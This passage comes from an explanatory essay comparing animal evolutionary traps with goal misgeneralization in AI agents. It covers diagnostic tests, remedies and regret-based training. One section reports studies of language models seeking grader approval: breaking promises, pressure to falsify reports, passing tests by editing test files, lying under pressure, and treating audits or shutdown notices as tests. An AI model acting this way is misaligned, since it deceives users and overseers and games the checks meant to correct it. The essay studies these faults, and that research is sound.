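A low d′ is ambiguous too if approach is the only response we measure. With chicken as the true target and toad as the false one, the baited crocodiles' d′ rose from −0.35 on the first night to 1.35 on the fifth. This doesn't show that their sense of smell improved, since they may have noticed the difference on the first night and eaten both anyway. A high d′ does show that an agent can tell the two apart, but to interpret a low one, researchers need a response that doesn't depend on what the agent wants, such as whether it starts sniffing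 again when the smell changes.

### Supplying information and looking inside

Supplying missing information is the most direct behavioural test. An agent that then gives up the false target was probably mistaken, but one that keeps pursuing it may just not have understood the information. The information often affects behaviour in other ways too. For example, a tall silhouette may also repel a hatchling, and a clearer instruction is also a stronger command.

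Looking inside an agent can settle some cases that behavioural tests can't. If the network represents the real target in new conditions but the agent doesn't act on it, as seems to happen in the cheese agent, the agent hasn't simply failed to see the target. If the network represents the target only in familiar conditions, the fault is probably perceptual. Editing the internal signal for the target shows whether the agent uses it, but the edit may change both what the agent perceives and what it pursues, as with channel 55. Failing to find a signal is weaker evidence than finding one, because the investigator may have looked in the wrong layer.

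### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can also change an agent's belief while keeping its task the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, did this with language models to look for a faulty goal they call "reward-seeking". During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue the grader's approval rather than what its users or developers want. Approval is a good proxy for good work as long as the grader rewards the right things.

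The obvious test is to tell the model in its prompt that the grader and the user want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example where this worked. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models often suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Another model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeking model can also pass this test.

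Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model the beliefs by training it further on synthetic documents. A language model wrote memos, news articles, academic papers and other texts set in a world where, say, OpenAI's grader gave higher marks to code with double quotation marks. There were about 4,600 documents for each version of the world. They described what the grader rewarded but avoided showing AI models acting on it, so that the trained model would have no behaviour to imitate.

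The preferences concerned three choices of programming style with no right answer: whether to use single or double quotation marks, whether to build a list in a single expression (a "list comprehension") or step by step in a loop, and whether to handle errors or stop when one occurred.

The effect of a single new belief was hard to interpret. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to please users might take the grader's preferences as a sign of what users prefer. The grader would then be a cue to the model's real target, users' satisfaction.

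To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with double quotes, the "grader gap" is

R(grader double, users single) − R(grader single, users double).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences, negative if it follows users' preferences, and zero if it follows neither. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control, since it should have little effect on a model that is writing code.

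The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but the method still didn't recover every known goal.

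### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The size of the rise varied by task. It was clear for short Python tasks, for example, but uncertain for a set of more realistic programming exercises.

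The researchers also taught beliefs about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its work only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

- **Early stage:** 40 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24 percent if it had learned the reverse.
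- **Late stage:** 87 percent and 9 percent.

The late model's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its word. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap at the early stage and a large one at the late stage.

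Two models supplied by Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files, and they showed a similar pattern. For list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

These results are good evidence of a faulty goal, because the models' behaviour followed a belief about the grader even when the documents said that someone else wanted the opposite. One transcript is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. In it, a late o3 copy recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it broke its promise because it reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer.

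Other transcripts are less clear. One copy recalled that the grader preferred single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double ones, so part of the gap may depend on what the models remember. The researchers considered whether later models absorb the documents better or have more time to recall them while reasoning, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the rise. A model might also treat the grader as the best guide to what OpenAI really wants, since OpenAI built it. This could explain a choice of quotation marks, but it is a strained explanation for a broken promise, since the leadership demands honesty according to the documents.

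The method doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run. A small gap on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change what the model believed while it worked. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asks whether the method works partly because models haven't yet learned to be suspicious of this kind of training text. Højmark and colleagues share this worry about future models.

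### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers can also compare a model's beliefs with its statements without further training. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they added two related questions, and if the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief.

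Under one test, a statement is a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, and a belief is inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. Suppose a model writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 percent, when it was 11.4 percent. If the model gives the same answer to neutral questions, it is honest but mistaken, much like an agent with faulty perception. If it answers those questions with 11.4 percent, it knows the truth but gave something else more weight.

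In early 2025, leading models lied in 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of situations. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Honesty scores have since risen a great deal. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished situations, the top model avoided lying 96.28 percent of the time as of October 2026. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* reports that more capable models now lie less often, though its author considers the correlation weak.

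The leaderboard score counts evasive answers, and cases where the model had no clear belief, as not lying. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. If that holds for the top model, it openly stated what it believed in only about 61 to 71 percent of situations. Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed system prompts to assert things it knew to be false.

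Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement meant to mislead, but they assume the situation produces that intention and don't check for it. They excluded obvious role-play, but a model might still treat some requests as fiction. The benchmark would then record a misreading of the situation as dishonesty.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

MASK and the contrastive study both depend on copying a model. Researchers can put one copy under pressure and question another in neutral terms, and neither test affects the other. Biologists can't copy a quoll, so they have to compare trained quolls with different, untrained ones, or test the same animal twice and accept that the first test may have changed it. AI researchers can also retrain an agent with the coin in new places, or change only one number in its network.

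But copies are a poor substitute for a sample of individuals. Højmark and colleagues based each promise-breaking rate on about 300 attempts by one model, which is like running 300 trials with a single quoll. This gives a precise rate for that model but little evidence about what another training run would produce. The hundreds of maze agents that differed only in their random seed are more like a sample of animals. Further training also produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly check what it had changed besides the intended belief.

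A bigger difference is that a language model may recognize a test. A hatchling in an arena may crawl oddly because the floor or the handling is strange, but it won't have worked out what the biologist hopes to see. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for how often its models internally treat an audit as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. An automated judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

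When a test relies on supplying information, a model that drops the wrong target after a clarification may have corrected a mistake, or it may have realised what the testers wanted. The second explanation could partly account for Gemini's full compliance with the clearest shutdown instructions, since Gemini had often written that the shutdown notice might be part of a challenge.

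## Which remedy fits which fault

Robertson and Blumstein list four ways to disarm an evolutionary trap: make it less attractive, block access to it, make it less harmful, or make the alternatives more attractive. Shielding the lamps behind a beach and adding white grids to solar panels both make a trap less attractive. Netting blocks access to commercial fish ponds, where red-necked grebes settle even though the fish are too large for their chicks to eat. Lamps at the base of a bridge make the alternative more attractive, keeping mayflies near the river instead of up on the asphalt.

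Making a trap less harmful may only partly solve the problem. Young African penguins look for food in cold water rich in chlorophyll, which held plenty of sardines and anchovies until people overfished them. The South African population has fallen by 5.6 percent a year since 1978. Limited experimental closures of fishing grounds raised its growth rate by up to 1 percent a year.

All these measures change the animal's surroundings, not the animal, so they can work without a full diagnosis. A net keeps out a grebe whether it misjudges the fish or just likes ponds full of fish. Robertson and Blumstein still recommend finding the behavioural mechanism first, because managers can't alter a cue until they know what it is. But to alter it, they only need to know which feature attracts the animal, not what the animal takes it for.

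### The beetles and the bottles

In September 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles in Western Australia. They put four bottles on open ground, and six males mounted them. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), none left until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. Crew reports in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that the males ignored bottles of other shades, so colour probably mattered. The bumps around the base also resembled the texture of a female's wing cases.

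Robertson and Blumstein write that the manufacturer later removed the bumps, which eliminated the trap. WGBH reports that brewers did this because they had learned about the beetles, though in Western Australia that story circulated as a rumour. Newer bottles are also mostly darker, so the missing bumps may not be the only reason males lost interest.

The shine of the glass may have mattered too. Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, hung glossy and matte blue traps near trees where a related jewel beetle was feeding. In sunshine, glossy traps attracted males an estimated 51 percent of the time and matte ones 14 percent. The total catches were closer, at 62 and 54 beetles, so a few of the matte traps must have caught many. Glossy model beetles drew about twice as many visitors as matte ones, but the visitors were no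 more likely to try to mate with them. Franklin and colleagues think reflections probably drew the males to the beer bottles. If so, smooth bottles might still attract males from a distance, and removing the bumps would mainly affect what the males did once they arrived.

We can't tell from the new bottles which fault the beetles had, because a male that mistook the old bottle for a female and a male that wanted brown, bumpy things should both ignore a dark, smooth one. Either way, the males still respond to the same features and may find them in other objects. In 2015, park rangers in Western Australia saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

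When people can't change the cue, they can try to train the animal to respond differently. In *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014) describe researchers training greater bilbies, small Australian marsupials, to treat cats as predators by pairing signs of a cat with unpleasant handling. Conservationists have also used taste aversion to teach quolls to avoid eating toads. The type of fault matters more for these methods, since an animal can't learn to avoid cats or toads unless it can recognise them. Greggor and colleagues say that some conservation problems need only a change in what animals perceive, while others need changes at several stages of learning.

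### Matching AI remedies to faults

AI developers can change the agent as easily as its surroundings, so they have more remedies to choose from. The table shows the expected effect of each remedy.

| Remedy | If perception is at fault | If the goal is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer input or instructions | Helps if the agent lacked the information | Little effect, unless the instruction is also a stronger command |
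| More varied appearances in training | Helps the agent recognise the target | Little effect if the proxy still earns the reward |
| Rejecting impossible targets | Corrects false beliefs about what the agent can reach | Lets through any wrong target that the agent can reach |
| Training where proxy and target come apart | Can help | Can help |
| Feedback on what the designer meant | Helps only if the agent can learn to see the difference | Can help |
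| Stopping to ask | Helps if the agent registers something unusual | Helps if the agent registers something unusual |

Varying the target's appearance during training improves perception only when the agent has to perceive the target to succeed. Suppose a designer trains the coin-game agent with coins of many colours on many backgrounds, but always places the coin at the right-hand end. The agent can still earn every reward by running right, so the training does little to teach it to recognise coins.

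### Rejecting imagined targets

Some agents plan by imagining situations and then trying to reach them. The generator, the part of the agent that imagines these situations, sometimes produces impossible ones. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied this in a grid game where the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. Some imagined targets could never occur, such as a picture of the game without the agent in it. Others were impossible only from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent can't drop the sword once it has picked it up, so it can't return to a situation where it had no sword.

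Zhao and colleagues added an "evaluator", a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each step, the evaluator revises its estimate D for the agent's previous position, using its estimate D′ for the new one:

D ← 1 + D′.

D′ is zero if the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the game has ended before it could. For a target three steps away, the estimates along the route settle at 3, 2 and 1. For an impossible target, no position has an estimate of zero, so the revisions keep pushing the estimates up. The agent can then reject targets that are out of reach according to the evaluator's estimates.

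Agents of this kind usually learn about targets from situations they actually reached, which are all possible. An evaluator trained only on those would have no examples of impossible targets and might approve them. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. Targets from other episodes can teach the evaluator that a situation the agent once reached may no longer be reachable.

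In one set of experiments, about 3 percent of the generator's targets were permanently impossible and about 5 percent temporarily so. These rates can still cause trouble in a long plan. If each target has an 8 percent chance of being impossible, independently of the others, a plan with five targets contains at least one impossible target with probability

1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34.

The problem could be worse if the agent overrates impossible targets and so prefers plans that contain them. With the evaluator, two types of planning agent made significantly fewer plans that included impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar levels. A third type, which learns from imagined steps, also performed better when it discarded the steps the evaluator rejected.

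Having an evaluator reject unreachable targets corrects an agent's false beliefs about what it can reach. This would not have helped the coin agent, because the wall at the end of the level is easy to reach and the evaluator would have approved it. Rejecting targets can reduce goal misgeneralization only when the wrong target is impossible to reach.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

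If an agent pursues a proxy, its designer can train it in situations where pursuing the proxy leads away from the intended target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these "distinguishing" levels and suggest finding them by looking for high regret, which is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable score.

Suppose that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and that the agent controlling it always goes to the corner.

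| Maze | Best score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In minimax-regret training, a second program, called the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Even if only one maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, the agent's regret in that maze is as high as it can be, so the adversary would keep choosing mazes like it. An adversary that picked levels where the agent scored lowest would be less useful, because it might choose mazes where the cheese is walled off, which teach the agent nothing.

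If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle have zero regret on every level. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, since otherwise the adversary could pick a level where it was higher. The average regret therefore can't exceed ε, however the mix of levels changes later. An agent that always went to the corner would have a regret of 1 in some mazes, so it could not meet a bound of ε = 0.05.

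The guarantee still requires suitable levels and correct rewards. It is weaker when the agent can't see everything, because even the best policy may then have some regret. It also doesn't depend on why the agent fails. An agent that wanted cheese but could recognise it only in the corner would have as much regret as one that wanted the corner.

### Where regret-based training failed

Real training may not get close to the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

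With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and chest games until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. (In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels had already made a large difference, so no single percentage is safe for every game.)

The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them, and the other also makes small edits to them. In the corner game, both methods prevented the error when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The replay method did poorly when such levels were much rarer, because it can only replay levels that have already been sampled. The editing method could prevent the error even when none of the original training levels were distinguishing, but only if its edits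 could create levels that were.

Estimating regret was also difficult. Calculating it requires the best achievable score, which in practice has to be estimated from the best score so far. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, which gives the adversary no reason to choose that level. In the key game, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on such estimates. When the researchers gave it the exact best scores, it remained robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

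These failures suggest that the method would be hardest to use in complicated tasks, where designers need it most. They may not know the best achievable score, or may be unable to create the situation in which the proxy fails.

### Telling the agent what was meant

Another approach is to have a person or a model judge what the agent does. In an early attempt with a language model as the judge, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*) trained a maze agent with the cheese in or near the top-right corner, then paused and showed GPT-4 what the agent had done. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4's response included the fact that the training mazes didn't separate the cheese from its location.

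The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. They had GPT-4 choose between pairs of these runs and built a new reward from its choices. They finished training the agent on the original mazes with this reward. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere for seven sizes of the training region around the corner, and did about as well as an ordinary agent for three others.

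The agent did not improve when the cheese was always in the same place. GPT-4 had judged runs in which the cheese was not in the corner, but the agent never trained in those mazes. In its training mazes, going to the corner still satisfied the new reward. Feedback on what the designer meant can therefore fail if the agent receives it only in situations where pursuing the proxy also achieves the intended goal.

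### When to stop and ask

If designers can't create distinguishing levels before they deploy an agent, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. A mentor who chooses the next action can correct either fault, because the agent doesn't need to know whether it has misread the situation or is pursuing the wrong goal. But the agent has to ask in time, and the coin agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

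Suppose an agent asks for help whenever its confidence in its next action falls below 60 percent. An agent that hasn't noticed the coin and one that has noticed it but doesn't want it may both be 99 percent confident that they should run right, in which case neither will ask. Lowering the agent's confidence everywhere would produce more requests, but most would come at unimportant moments.

### The wrong remedy

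Better perception doesn't fix a faulty goal, as the two thirsty agents show. Agent A wants water and gives a shiny road a 95 percent chance of being water, while agent B values shine itself at 0.90. With a perfect water detector, agent B would know the road is dry and still approach it. The maze agent that often ignores cheese seems to have a similar problem, since it already registers the cheese and strengthening that signal made no difference.

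Now suppose that we change agent A's values instead. It still values water at +1, but we make it dislike dry ground more, at −d. Its expected value for approaching is

0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−d).

This falls below zero only when d is more than 19. At d = 20 it is −0.05, so agent A avoids the road. But if ponds look the same to it, it will avoid them too. We have exchanged one error for another without improving its ability to tell roads from ponds. Planigales may have made a similar exchange when they stopped eating native frogs after a bad experience with a toad.

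Developers could mistake faulty perception for a faulty goal and retrain only the last layers of a network. If the early layers discard the difference between two objects, no new reward will teach the last layers to treat them differently.

### Why a cure does not reveal the fault

Retraining the whole network avoids that problem. Suppose we train both thirsty agents among ponds, dry shiny roads and dull pools of water, and reward them only for reaching water. Agent A has to learn to tell ponds from roads. Agent B may already be able to, but it has to learn to seek water instead of shine. Training strengthens whatever connections raise the reward, so it can correct both agent A's poor detector and agent B's misplaced preference. Afterwards both agents go to water and ignore roads, so we can't tell from their success which fault each one had.

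The same is true of the coin agents that learned to find coins after seeing a few in unusual places. Researchers who want to know which fault an agent had should therefore keep a copy from before the retraining. They could teach this copy to report where the coin is, without rewarding it for reaching coins, and then let it play. If it began to collect coins in unusual places, the fault was probably in its perception. If it reported the coins' positions correctly but still ran past them, recognising coins was not enough, though the part of the network that learned to report them might not be connected to the part that chooses actions.

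Even someone who only wants the agent to work has reason to find out which fault it had, because the answer could help predict where the repaired agent will fail next. An agent that has learned to recognise coins on a few new backgrounds may miss them on another, whereas an agent that could always recognise coins and has now learned to pursue them should cope with that background.

Retraining can also appear to work while the old target keeps its value. In Brown and Young's model of agents that learn to reach coloured shapes, training on a new target changes the agent's values only until that target is attractive enough. In a simplified version, features don't affect one another and training stops once the target is worth 10. An agent that trains on a blue diamond ends up valuing blue at 5 and diamonds at 5. If it then trains on a blue cross, the cross starts at 5 because it is blue, and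 training adds 2.5 to each of its features. The agent now values blue at 7.5 and crosses at 2.5, and it still values diamonds at 5.

The blue cross is worth 10, so the agent reaches it reliably and seems to have learned its new task. But a blue diamond is worth 12.5, so an agent that meets both will favour the diamond. Real agents learn about some features faster than others, so the exact numbers would differ. Designers could reduce this risk by leaving the old target in the maze without a reward during retraining, so that the agent loses time whenever it goes to it.
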